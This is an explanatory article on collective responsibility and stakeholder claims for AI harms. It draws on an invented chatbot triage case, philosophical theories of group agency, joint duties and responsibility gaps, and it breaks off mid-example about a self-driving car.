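# Collective responsibility for AI outcomes and the claim that all of humanity are stakeholders

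## What do "collective responsibility" and "stakeholder" mean?

Collective responsibility belongs to a group as a whole, not only to its individual members. A stakeholder is a person or group that can affect a decision or be affected by it. Stricter definitions, from management theory, also require a legitimate claim. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often use the two ideas together. They hold that many people, perhaps all of humanity, share responsibility for AI's effects on the world, and that all of humanity has a stake in decisions about AI.

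Responsibility concerns who must answer for AI outcomes and act on them, while a stake concerns whose interests, consent or vote should count. Both terms have several senses, and a conclusion that holds in one sense can be false in another.

### One case, five kinds of responsibility

A woman with diabetes feels sick and short of breath. She describes her symptoms to a chatbot, which replies that she can wait two days before seeing a doctor. She has diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill without prompt treatment, and by the time she reaches a hospital she has suffered lasting harm. The company that makes the chatbot has no office, staff or property in her country.

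This case is invented but draws on real facts. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, varying the circumstances of each in 16 ways. The product rated 52% of the true emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, as less urgent than they were. Because this was a stress test using written cases, the figure does not give the error rate among actual patients.

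The chatbot's reply helped cause the harm. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome (lawyers call this the NESS test). Here the set might contain her illness, the words she typed, the reply, her trust in it and the long journey to the nearest clinic. Without the reply, she would have set out for the clinic that day, so the other conditions would not have been sufficient for the harm.

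Her own wording passes the same test if a fuller description would have produced a better reply, as it plausibly would have. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes what it calls the largest user study of language models for medical decisions by the public. Almost 1,300 volunteers took medical scenarios to a chatbot. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that accuracy was under 35% for the diagnosis and about 44% for the right course of action, lower than when the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models. The study used older models (GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3), and newer ones may be better at getting the missing facts from a user, but it is still good evidence that a user's words can be one of the causes.

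By this test, the causes include the engineers who trained the model, the managers who released it, the model itself and arguably the people whose writing served as training data. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but they deny that it can have duties or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act differently. Most philosophers and legal scholars agree with this conclusion, though not always for the same reason.

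An actor is to blame only if it meets further conditions. According to Porter and colleagues, it must have caused the outcome, had a practical choice not to cause it, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a moral duty or the standard of care people expect of one another. If the company's testers had seen the chatbot play down emergencies and its managers had released it anyway, the company would meet all of these conditions. If no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, the company could not have foreseen the harm and would not be to blame, even though its product clearly caused it. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody seems to meet the conditions.

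Liability means being subject to punishment or owing compensation for a harm. In common-law countries, people usually seek compensation through the law of negligence. The woman would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her harm, and that the duty covered this sort of harm. Liability can exist without blame. Strict product liability makes producers pay for defective products without proof of negligence, and employers often have to pay for their employees' wrongs. Blame can also exist without any liability that a court can enforce, and the missing office matters in such cases.

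Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, faced this problem in January 2025 with the companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. According to the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the companies said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante ordered a limit on their use of Italian users' data. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing of Italian users' personal data*, it later concluded that the companies had unquestionably offered their service to people in Italy, so European data protection law applied to them and required them to appoint a representative in the Union. That dispute concerned personal data, and a claim for bodily injury would still need a court that accepts the case and assets that the court can reach.

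When the maker is out of reach, people tend to bring their claim against whoever is nearby. If a nurse at a local clinic had passed on the chatbot's reply, the woman could sue the nurse far more easily than the company. Porter and colleagues report this worry in medicine, where the clinician may become a "liability sink" for faults in a system that other people designed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) distinguishes being responsible, which depends on what an agent did, from holding an agent responsible, which is something other people do. The border changes who can hold the company responsible without changing how much it is to blame.

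Answerability means owing others an explanation and justification of one's part in an outcome, and it requires neither blame nor liability. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) starts from the ability of rational beings to account for their actions. They can justify an action by giving the reasons that made it right, or excuse it by conceding that it was unjustified but giving good reasons for the fear, anger or confusion behind it. Someone whose answers are poor still has this ability. Gardner thinks that earlier legal philosophers put too much emphasis on who should pay or suffer, and so missed how far the moral importance of liability depends on this more basic ability to answer.

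Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people have a duty to answer for their actions, not just the ability to. They must be able to justify what they do to everyone it affects, with reasons that others can understand. So the company owes the woman an explanation even if it has a good justification, such as that its chatbot sends far more people to hospital in time than it keeps away. But Buddeberg notes that when nobody understands why a model produced an output, a human supervisor can at best explain the intentions behind its use. The company could then answer for its decision to offer medical advice in her country, but hardly for the particular sentence that misled her.

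Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about a better state of affairs, with some judgement left to the agent about how. An agent can have this duty without having caused anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Robert Goodin with observing that whoever caused a harm may not be the one able to remedy it. The woman's health ministry may have done nothing wrong and still be the only body that can warn the public quickly, while the company has a duty to repair its product.

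Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the holder's other duties. An on-screen instruction to check every reply with a doctor is clear, but a woman who turned to the chatbot because she had no doctor nearby cannot follow it.

### A group's own responsibility and its members' shares

When several people are involved, "they are responsible" is ambiguous. Chant (2014) uses the example of a gang of bank robbers. The phrase can refer to shared responsibility, which means that each robber is responsible for her own contribution. Few people would dispute this. It can also refer to collective responsibility in the strict sense, which means that the gang is responsible in some way that does not reduce to the responsibility of each robber.

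The chatbot case could involve both shared and collective responsibility. The company might share responsibility for the harm with a local phone operator that sold the chatbot as part of its service and a regulator that ignored complaints. The company's own part is collective. Even if every engineer and manager who worked on that version had left before the woman fell ill, the company would still owe her an answer, and perhaps money. David Cooper, a philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave the general reason in 1968: a collective can survive a change of members, so statements about it do not translate into statements about particular individuals.

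H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948 because it blames people for what others did, and later critics object that groups have no minds and so cannot intend anything. Christian List and Philip Pettit reply that some groups are agents, because they can represent the world, pursue aims and act on both. Most defenders of collective responsibility apply it only to organised groups of this kind, such as companies and states, and not to what Peter French calls an aggregate, a mere collection of people. An AI company easily qualifies as a group agent, while the millions of people who use its chatbot are an aggregate. However, *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020) argues that even a group that is not an agent can be collectively responsible.

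Whether a group's members share its blame is a separate question. Most writers agree that members who openly resisted the group's actions should not be blamed for them.

### Five ways of having a stake

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, defines stakeholders in its recommendation on AI as all organisations and individuals "involved in, or affected by, AI systems, directly or indirectly". This includes nearly everyone alive, but being a stakeholder implies little until someone specifies what stakeholders are entitled to claim.

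The least demanding claim is that one's interests count. Under what Buddeberg calls a "right to consideration", the company must take possible harm to the woman into account even if she never asks it to. It could do this without contacting her, and an infant can have this kind of stake too. A "right to justification", which Buddeberg connects with the philosopher Rainer Forst, also requires the company to give her reasons. Other people can demand those reasons on her behalf.

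Having a say means taking part in the decision, whether by vote, through a representative or in a consultation that can still change the outcome. Someone with a say can be overruled, but someone with a veto can block the decision by withholding consent. In ordinary medicine, patients have a veto over their own treatment, since a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, but not over which scanner the hospital buys. Similarly, the woman could have refused to use the chatbot but could not have blocked its release in her country.

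Someone can have a claim to part of the gains without having a say in decisions. The beneficiary of a trust, for example, receives income from investments that other people choose. Developers who state a mission to benefit humanity are offering something closer to this than to a vote. The statement "all of humanity are stakeholders" is close to a truism if it means that everyone's interests count, but a radical proposal if it means that each of some eight billion people gets a veto.

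### Why a stake does not bring responsibility with it

The OECD (2024) recommendation distinguishes the two in its wording. It describes its principles as "relevant to all stakeholders", but its call to act is addressed to "AI actors", the smaller group who play an active role in an AI system's lifecycle.

A farmer who has never used AI can still have a large stake in it. Automated trading may move the price of her crop, a bank's software may turn down her loan, and a serious accident with AI could harm her as much as anyone. Yet she caused none of this, is not to blame or liable for it, and owes nobody an explanation. An engineer who designs chips for training AI models has a stake for the same reasons, but she also has some responsibility because the models depend on her work. How much responsibility she has depends on what she could foresee and control. Someone can also have responsibility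 with hardly any stake. For example, the manager who approved the chatbot's release in the woman's country will probably never be a patient there.

The farmer's case is less clear for forward-looking responsibility. The political theorist Iris Marion Young held that everyone who takes part in the processes behind a structural injustice shares a duty to change those processes. A structural injustice is an unjust disadvantage that many people produce while acting within accepted rules. Young included the victims, though she expected more of people with more power. The philosopher Karl-Otto Apel held that all human beings are co-responsible for discovering common problems and for solving them through argument. Buddeberg applies both ideas to AI. If Apel is right, even the farmer has a duty to join the public discussion of AI as far as she can. This duty is much weaker than the company's and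 may not deserve the same name, but it means we can safely say she has "no responsibility" only for harms already done.

### Greenhouse gases, ozone and AI

An effect is diffuse when many sources add to it, many people feel it, and nobody can trace one person's loss to one source. It crosses borders when the people who suffer it live under different governments from the people who produce it. The effects of carbon dioxide emissions are diffuse and cross borders. The gas spreads through the whole atmosphere wherever it is emitted, and a family that loses its harvest to drought cannot trace the loss to a particular power station. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were similar. They drifted into the upper atmosphere and destroyed ozone, which exposed people in many countries to more ultraviolet light.

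The woman's case has one victim, one reply and one company, and a stored record of the conversation could connect them. Some AI harms are more diffuse. Suppose that thousands of patients in her country came to prefer chatbots to clinics, and that clinics closed because they had too few patients. No single conversation would explain the closures, and the chatbots might come from several companies in several countries. AI's effects on wages, prices and news seem likely to be diffuse in the same way.

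The largest difference is who decides. Greenhouse gases come from the daily choices of billions of people, though large firms and states have far more influence than most. A few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, decide what to build and when to release it. Drawing on *Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, Buddeberg describes a data-processing industry controlled by very few companies, most of them American. In this respect AI is more like CFCs, which a few chemical companies made and governments agreed to restrict in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Those companies could switch to other refrigerants, but AI has no such obvious substitute because its wanted and unwanted effects often come from the same abilities. Buddeberg adds that people can now hardly avoid using AI.

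Concentration makes some remedies easier. A company that repairs a chatbot on its own servers repairs it for all its users, whereas nobody can repair all the world's exhaust pipes at once. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up much of this control. Concentration also means that the executives who approve a model's release cannot claim, as a motorist can about her emissions, that their own actions make almost no difference. Other people in the chain are closer to the motorist's position. Buddeberg points to the workers in East Africa and South-East Asia who prepare training data for very low pay, and to the users, very few of whom know how much of this work goes into the systems they use.

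## Can humanity as a whole be responsible for anything?

People often say that humanity is building advanced AI, or must make sure it goes well. Taken literally, these statements treat humanity as something that can act and have duties. Philosophers have worked out what a group needs in order to act and have duties, mostly by thinking about companies.

### What makes a company an agent

In 1979 Peter French argued that a corporation can be a moral person because it has an internal decision structure. This structure consists of an organisation chart, which fixes who decides what, and rules for when a decision counts as the corporation's own. When a board votes under those rules to release a product, the corporation has a reason for the release, even if each director voted for a different private reason. French called such organisations conglomerates and distinguished them from aggregates,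 such as crowds. Critics replied that the difference is one of degree, since some crowds have leaders and some companies barely have a working chain of command.

Christian List and Philip Pettit count something as an agent if it represents the world, has aims and acts on the basis of both. Even a thermostat arguably meets this test, so responsibility must require more. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) adds that a responsible agent must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, must have or be reasonably able to get the information it needs to judge its options, and must have enough freedom and control over its choice. Many animals pursue goals, but we do not blame them, because they cannot make moral judgements.

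The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of a group's beliefs was only a metaphor. In his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that most workers are. List replies that social scientists cannot explain what some groups do without treating them as agents. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its aims and its beliefs about the market, and theorists of the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List concedes that these explanations are simplistic, and claims only that they create a presumption in favour of real group agents.

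One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987 with the loss of almost 200 lives. An inquiry found very bad safety standards throughout the operating company. The law focused on individual guilt, but no individual's liability matched the scale of the disaster. Blaming the company itself would close this responsibility gap, but List warns that wanting to close a gap does not prove that a responsible agent exists. The company must itself meet the conditions for responsibility. If pedestrians converge on a town centre in a way that nobody could have foreseen and some are hurt, there may be no one to blame.

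### A committee that disagrees with its members

Suppose a frontier developer will release a model only if the model is safe in ordinary use and its safeguards work against deliberate misuse. A committee of three decides, and its members hold these views.

| | The model is safe | The safeguards work | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
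| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority is not. It accepts two statements and rejects their combination.

The committee needs a single answer, and which one it reaches depends on how it votes, even if no member's opinion changes. If it votes on the two separate questions and infers the answer to the third, it concludes that both conditions hold and releases the model, although two of its three members think it should not. If it votes only on whether both conditions hold, it withholds the model, but then it cannot consistently endorse the majority view on both of the separate questions.

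List uses a starker version of the example, which goes back to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on how courts decide. It adds a third requirement, that the company's monitoring would catch misuse, and each of the three members doubts a different requirement. Every requirement then passes by two votes to one, so a committee that votes on them separately will release the model even though all three members believe that it should not. If only those who supported a decision can be responsible for it, nobody is responsible for this one. List reports that, in general, a democratic group that wants consistent views on several logically connected questions cannot always follow the majority on every question.

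So a group's judgement does not seem to be a simple sum of its members' judgements. Knowing how each member would answer "Do both hold?" is not enough to work out the committee's answer. We also need their answers to the other questions and the rule for combining them. But the example does not show that the committee has a mind apart from its members. Their opinions and their rule still fully determine the result, and an individualist can say that each member is responsible for her own votes and for accepting a rule that produces such results.

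### The individualist objection

H. D. Lewis held that nobody is to blame for what others do, and he was about as sure of this as of any principle in ethics. In *Collective Responsibility* (1948), he considers a burglary involving a habitual thief, a reluctant novice, an informant with a grudge and a receiver of the stolen goods. He counts this as several crimes, with each person guilty in proportion to his own part. He accepts that a court may proceed against a corporation as if it were one person, and that a teacher may punish a whole class when she cannot find the culprit. In his view, these are practical devices and do not make the innocent pupils guilty.

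Jan Narveson (2002), in *Collective Responsibility*, also holds that only individuals bear responsibility, and treats wars and genocides as sums of individual actions. He argues that if a crime were irreducibly collective, nobody could justly divide the blame or punishment among the group's members.

List thinks the objection confuses what an action depends on with whose action it is. A person cannot act without her muscles and her cerebellum, but the action is still hers. In the same way, a company cannot act without its staff, but the company is still the agent. The comparison is imperfect, because an engineer can refuse to take part and a cerebellum cannot. List allows for this by accepting that managers who carry out a decision, directors who authorise it and founders who designed the organisation can all be responsible for what they knowingly did. He denies only that their shares of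 responsibility must always add up to the organisation's.

Marion Smiley argues in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs* that the requirement to have intentions, which sceptics say groups can't meet, comes from one particular, Kantian notion of moral responsibility. She sketches another notion that suits corporations, clubs and nations.

List's argument about whose action it is seems stronger. Narveson's worry about punishment is harder to answer. List suggests fines and operating bans for guilty companies, but these also hurt employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong. In practice the two sides are close, since Lewis would also let a court fine the ferry company. They disagree about whether the company is really guilty, which matters most when no individual did anything seriously wrong.

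Lewis and List do not disagree about humanity. Lewis was writing partly against theologians who spoke of the "collective guilt of man", and he objected that if everyone shares in everyone's wrongdoing, moral distinctions between one person's conduct and another's disappear. Hannah Arendt later made a similar complaint about collective guilt. List defends group responsibility only for groups organised well enough to be agents.

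### Companies, states, the AI industry and humanity

A frontier developer is an agent, but whether it can make moral judgements depends on how it is organised. A company can make them if its safety staff can stop a release on moral grounds, but may be unable to if its board hears only about revenue. This seems to give companies an incentive to organise badly so that they avoid responsibility. List answers that governments should license powerful organisations for high-stakes work only if they can show that they have the procedures a responsible agent needs. Under that rule, a ferry company without those procedures should never have been allowed to run ferries.

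The other two conditions depend more on the particular decision. A company can learn what its products are likely to do at least as well as any individual can, but it may still lack the information to foresee a particular failure. It may also argue that competition left it no choice. That argument is weak if the board considered a delay and rejected it, because the company then had a safer option, even if it was expensive.

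A newer difficulty arises when AI systems do part of the company's work. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, argues that a company understands moral matters through its human members, and is to blame for an action only if it could apply that understanding to the action. On this view, a developer that let AI agents decide on a release, with no human in a suitable role, might not be to blame for the release at all. List, who is more open to artificial moral agents, suggests in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021) that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or some arrangement transfers the liability to someone else, or both.

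States also qualify, at least those with working governments. Storrs-Fox gives the example of Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk. Many of the people involved may each deserve only a little blame. The prime minister apologised on behalf of the state, which makes sense if the state itself did wrong. States vary in how much control they have over AI. A small country without an AI company has little influence over which models exist, but more over how its own hospitals use them.

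The AI industry is a collection of agents, and probably not an agent itself. Its companies have separate boards and plans, and often opposed interests, and they have no procedure for combining their judgements into one. They can still act together, for instance by agreeing on a common safety test. List calls this joint or collective action and notes that it needs no additional agent. If the companies set up an association with the power to bind them, it could become an agent, though only for the matters they had handed over to it. Until then, "the industry was reckless" is best read in Quinton's way, as a claim about most of the companies.

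Humanity has no shared decision procedure, so nothing counts as its judgement about AI, and it has no way to act on one. The United Nations is the nearest thing to a common body, but its members are states, and most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. List's argument from explanation doesn't help either, because a company's own beliefs and aims are enough to explain why it trained a model, without reference to humanity's. Economists sometimes imagine a single planner for the whole world, but they use the planner to work out what would be best, not to explain what happened.

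### Bystanders who could have organised

Perhaps a group can be responsible without being an agent. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that a random collection of people can sometimes be responsible. In one of her cases, a man beats another to death in front of several strangers. Two or more of them could very probably overpower him without serious injury to themselves, but nobody intervenes. Held would blame the strangers for failing to act as a group. If it isn't obvious what the group should do, she thinks they may instead be to blame for not organising themselves to decide.

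CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021) quotes Held's conditions for blaming a random collection of people: what to do must be obvious to a reasonable person, and the expected outcome must be clearly favourable. The article applies these conditions to an assault that other passengers failed to stop. The passengers could have called the police or overcome the attacker together, they saw no weapon, and none of them would have objected if another had helped. Schmid emphasises a similar point in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*. He thinks strangers can be collectively to blame if they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together, and that this knowledge matters more than organisation.

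People worldwide have no such knowledge about AI. Reasonable people disagree about whether to slow its development, how to regulate it and which dangers matter most, and it is not obvious that any one proposal would turn out well. Eight billion people also cannot see who else is ready to help, as passengers in a railway carriage can.

A passage from Held that List quotes raises a further problem for applying Held's argument to humanity. When an organised group is responsible for an omission, it does not follow that each member is. But a random collection is nothing more than its members, so if it is responsible, each of them seems to be responsible too. By this reasoning, if all of humanity were to blame for a harm from AI, a farmer who has never heard of the company that caused it would also be to blame, which is hard to believe.

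The argument works much better for small groups. If five researchers at a company all know that a manager has hidden a dangerous test result and could safely expose it together, they are in much the same position as the passengers. The heads of a few frontier developers may sometimes be in that position too, when they know of a danger they could remove by agreement.

### A duty to form a group

Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, thinks that Held describes even the small cases wrongly. She argues that only agents can have duties, and the strangers as a group are not an agent. The individuals failed in a duty they held jointly, so any blame falls on each of them individually. In her example, five passers-by find an injured driver whom none of them could save alone. Two secure the road, one calls an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid.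 No single person had a duty to save the driver, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but the five had a joint duty to do so because they could succeed together.

People can have a joint duty only if they can share a goal and have some grounds for thinking that others will do their part. Schwenkenbecher compares two ways in which five million people might cut their carbon emissions. They act together if they belong to a campaign with a common target and each counts on the others, but not if each cuts emissions privately without assuming that anyone else will, even though their efforts still add up.

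A person's duty to contribute also depends on the others. It lasts until the goal is reached or she has reason to believe that too few people will help, though she must first make a reasonable effort to persuade them. This threatens to let everyone off. Suppose that three developers each promise to delay a dangerous model if the other two do. All three promises are sincere and nobody delays anything, because each company is waiting. Schwenkenbecher takes a solution from Robert Goodin. Each must also commit itself to delaying if the others would delay in response. The others have already promised exactly that, so every company now has to act. (This leaves open how each company could check that its rivals had kept their word, which would probably be the harder problem.)

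Some tasks are too complicated for people to carry out just by coordinating with each other. Individuals may then have a duty to create an organisation that can do the job, an idea Schwenkenbecher links to the work of Stephanie Collins. The founders cannot guarantee what the organisation will do, because they will no longer control its decisions. Schwenkenbecher therefore separates the duty to create the organisation from the duty to do the job. For example, individuals may owe it to others to help set up an international AI regulator, which would then have the duty to regulate well.

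She doubts that all humans can have even a joint duty of this kind. They cannot currently agree on a common goal or know whether enough others will contribute. She admits that these obstacles are practical rather than logical, so better communication and institutions could remove them. Smaller sets of people, such as the officials who negotiate treaties, can already act jointly.

Bill Wringe makes a bolder claim in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*. He argues that the "global collective", meaning all the rational agents alive at a given time, can have obligations although it is not an agent. He worries that everyone's right to subsistence might seem not to exist if no existing body can secure it, and he would assign the duty to humanity as a whole in such cases. The same reasoning would apply to a right to protection from a worldwide danger from AI, if no state or company could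 provide the protection.

Wringe distinguishes between whoever has an obligation and the people it addresses. For example, small children in a theatre ought not to make much noise, but their parents must make sure they don't. He suggests that the German people in 1945 may have had a responsibility to bring members of the Nazi regime to justice, even though no German state existed to do it. No individual could hold a trial, but individuals could help build a state with courts, and the collective responsibility gave them a reason to do so.

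Schwenkenbecher replies that nobody can have a duty that someone else do something. Parents, for example, have a duty to teach their children to behave, but they can't guarantee that the children will. She also thinks Wringe confuses the duty to solve the problem, which only an organised group could carry out, with each person's duty to contribute.

The dispute is largely about what a group must be able to do now to be responsible. Wringe thinks it is enough that the world's population could organise itself. He points out that a man with no money can still owe a debt if he can get money from the bank. But the debtor is already an agent and can go to the bank himself, whereas humanity can only start to organise itself through the actions of particular people. In *Global obligations, collective capacities, and 'ought implies can'* (2020), Wringe answers that critics are wrong to apply the usual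 principle, that one can only be obliged to do what one can do, to things that people do together. His later paper *What Can We Do?* adds that people can appropriately feel collective regret over a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, provided that they could have formed an agent that would have prevented it.

This may rescue the idea that humanity can have an obligation, but it gives much less help in deciding what to do. Wringe concedes that it will often be unclear which individuals must do what, and says the same is true of many complex moral situations. The difficulty is serious for AI, because an obligation on everyone to make AI safe does not specify what each person must do. It could require an engineer to report a fault, a voter to support a treaty, or a farmer to do nothing.

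### Apel's co-responsibility

Karl-Otto Apel bases everyone's co-responsibility for finding and solving common problems on communication rather than group action. He was responding to the planet-wide effects of science and technology, which no individual's ordinary duties seemed to cover. Buddeberg explains that people have this responsibility as members of a community that communicates, and that it includes making sure somebody takes on the resulting tasks.

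Apel thinks people already presuppose this co-responsibility before anyone assigns them a role. Anyone who seriously asks whether she has it is asking for reasons, and so treats others as people who can give reasons and challenge hers. He did not mean it to replace ordinary responsibility, so an engineer is still responsible for her own design. Co-responsibility is supposed to explain how communities come to assign roles like hers and how they can revise them.

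The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the commitments people make in a discussion extend beyond it. Someone who joins a discussion of AI may well be committed to listening and to answering objections honestly, but it does not obviously follow that she had a duty to join, or that she must help to solve the problem afterward. The argument also requires a community that includes everyone. People who cannot read the language of the debate, or who live under governments that punish dissent, belong to that community in principle but can hardly take part.

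Apel's view therefore supports a modest duty better than a demanding one. Buddeberg says people are jointly responsible to different degrees, depending on their power to act. A minister who can open a public inquiry into AI can do much to bring about the discussion Apel wants, while a villager without an internet connection may only be able to talk to her neighbours.

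## Who answers when many people helped cause an AI harm?

Humanity as a whole may be unable to bear blame for an AI harm, but particular people and companies usually helped to cause it. Philosophers disagree about whether too few of these contributors meet the conditions for responsibility, or so many do that nobody can hold them all to account.

### Many hands and responsibility gaps

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for its results. One official drafts the policy, others advise on it, a minister signs it, and each can truthfully say that the others contributed. Porter and colleagues regard AI as a worse case of the same problem, because so many people influence a system's behaviour that it is extremely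 difficult to trace responsibility fairly to any one of them.

In 2004, Andreas Matthias raised a different worry, about machines that learn. As *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* summarises his argument, we can fairly blame someone for an event only if they could to some extent predict and control it, and machine learning can make both very difficult. We cannot blame the machine either, since people programmed it and it does not seem to be a moral agent. Matthias called this lack of anyone to blame a responsibility gap.

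One of his examples, quoted in the overview *Responsibility Gaps*, is a system that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but have taken much less care to prevent false alarms, which can cause a healthy patient great financial, practical and emotional harm. Perhaps no designer could have predicted a particular patient's false alarm, but the designers knew that there would be false alarms and accepted them. Much of the dispute about responsibility gaps is over whether responsibility requires foreseeing the particular error or only errors of that kind.

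*Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people strongly feel someone should bear and how much the leading theories let us assign. A flood that everyone did their best to contain leaves no gap, because it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to take the blame. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defines a gap more strictly, as a case in which a very simple agent, such as a machine, does something for which no one is responsible, although a human who did the same thing would be.

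The two problems can occur separately. Someone who trains and uses a model alone could leave a responsibility gap even though nobody else was involved, and a government department can lose track of who decided what without using any computers. The problems can also overlap, as *Responsibility Gaps* notes, when many small contributions add up to a large harm and none carries much blame. Clearer roles and better records should help with the problem of many hands, but they would do little about a gap, because a complete record might only confirm that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

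Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the AI gap reduces to one of two other problems, depending on what sort of agent we take an AI system to be. If the system has no morally relevant agency, we would naturally conclude that its behaviour comes from the choices of the people who made and used it, which is the problem of many hands. If its agency does matter morally, we have to stop looking for a responsible individual and accept that a collective may be responsible.

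*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* makes a similar argument about the problem of many hands, using the golem, the artificial servant of Jewish legend. Rabbi Loew made the golem alone, so it was obviously his work. Engineers, data curators, executives, buyers and regulators all play a part in a modern AI system, and the article attributes responsibility gaps to this fragmentation rather than to anything peculiar to machines.

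This explains a good deal, since most powerful AI systems have many makers. It works less well for someone who trains and uses a model alone. There are no other contributors to make responsibility unclear, but she may still be unable to predict what the model will do. Holding a collective responsible also needs more argument, because the collective itself would have to meet the conditions for responsibility.

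### Can a collective fill the gap?

Isaac Taylor examined that possibility in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He considered whether existing philosophical models of collective responsibility could be used to identify someone to hold responsible when no individual qualifies. In his view, they mostly don't help. Some don't apply to the AI cases, and the responsibility that follows from the others is not enough to remove the problems people associate with having nobody responsible.

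Both difficulties could arise with AI. The engineers, sellers and users of an AI system rarely have the common knowledge that would let strangers on a train stop an assault together. A company is a better candidate for collective responsibility because it is a group agent. But if its managers could not have foreseen a fault, the company probably could not have either, so blaming the company would be no easier to justify than blaming the managers.

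If the company is to blame instead, a patient who wants compensation may not care whether a person or the company pays. But someone who wants the wrongdoer to feel guilty, or wants a punishment that spares innocent employees, will still be unsatisfied. How much Taylor's conclusion should worry us therefore depends partly on which of these aims matters most.

In a short reply, Wood (2024) says that discussions like Taylor's are philosophically interesting but must take account of how armed forces actually work. In his view, one or more people will in almost all cases be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy "autonomous" weapons and for everything that follows.

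This reply is strong because unpredictability does not excuse someone who knew about it. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that she cannot tell whom it will hit can be responsible for risking people's lives, even if she could not foresee who would die. The same goes for an executive who knowingly releases an unpredictable chatbot. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, adds that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will rather than replace it.

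Two doubts remain. First, armed forces have a chain of command, whereas the release of a commercial model may involve several committees, a series of updates and thousands of other businesses that build on it. Second, it is unclear whether responsibility for a decision carries over to everything that follows, however strange. The title of Taylor's reply to Wood, *Responsibility for What?*, fairly describes what still divides the two positions. A hospital that buys a well-tested diagnostic tool is responsible for buying it, but it is much less certain whether the hospital is also to blame for a freak error five years later.

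### Answering for harm without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks an AI harm usually leaves an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible at once, rather than the gap that others worry about. He reaches this conclusion by focusing on answerability instead of blame.

He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Neither condition requires her to have done anything wrong. He does not claim that the conditions are necessary, so people may become answerable in other ways.

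Kiener's model is a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over and kills a child in an accident he could not have foreseen. The driver still caused the death, and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people, so the child's parents can demand an answer from him. He may simply answer that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. Kiener thinks the driver owes them this answer even if they already know that he was careful.

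The argument for this view starts from an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a parent has a reason to take the children to the beach but fails to, even with a good excuse, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Kiener extends this to obligations to guard against harm. The driver took every precaution, but the child they were meant to protect died. If he treated the death as nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the family and hurt them further. Giving them an answer is part of the next best thing he can do.

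Most philosophers do not accept answerability of this kind. David Shoemaker, for instance, thinks we are answerable only for what reflects our judgement. The driver does not endorse any reason for hitting pedestrians, and he has no grounds for driving differently in future. One could also say that he owes the family kindness because of what they have suffered, without being responsible for the death. Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive and offers it as the best explanation of what the driver owes. The driver does seem to owe the parents more than a passing witness does, although this does not settle whether we should call the difference responsibility.

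Answerability without fault is much milder than strict liability, because someone answerable in Kiener's sense can still avoid blame by showing that she took proper care.

### Carol, Dan and the self-driving car

When an AI system causes harm, more than one person has usually contributed to it. Kiener contrasts two blameless people. Carol is the lead engineer who developed a self-driving vehicle's neural networks, and Dan operates or owns the vehicle.

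In one version, an anomaly in Carol's system makes the vehicle accelerate, although she tested it rigorously. At the same time, Dan's settings also make it accelerate, which he didn't know they could do. Either one alone would have caused the crash. This is overdetermination, as when two assassins' bullets hit a victim at the same moment and each would have been fatal by itself.

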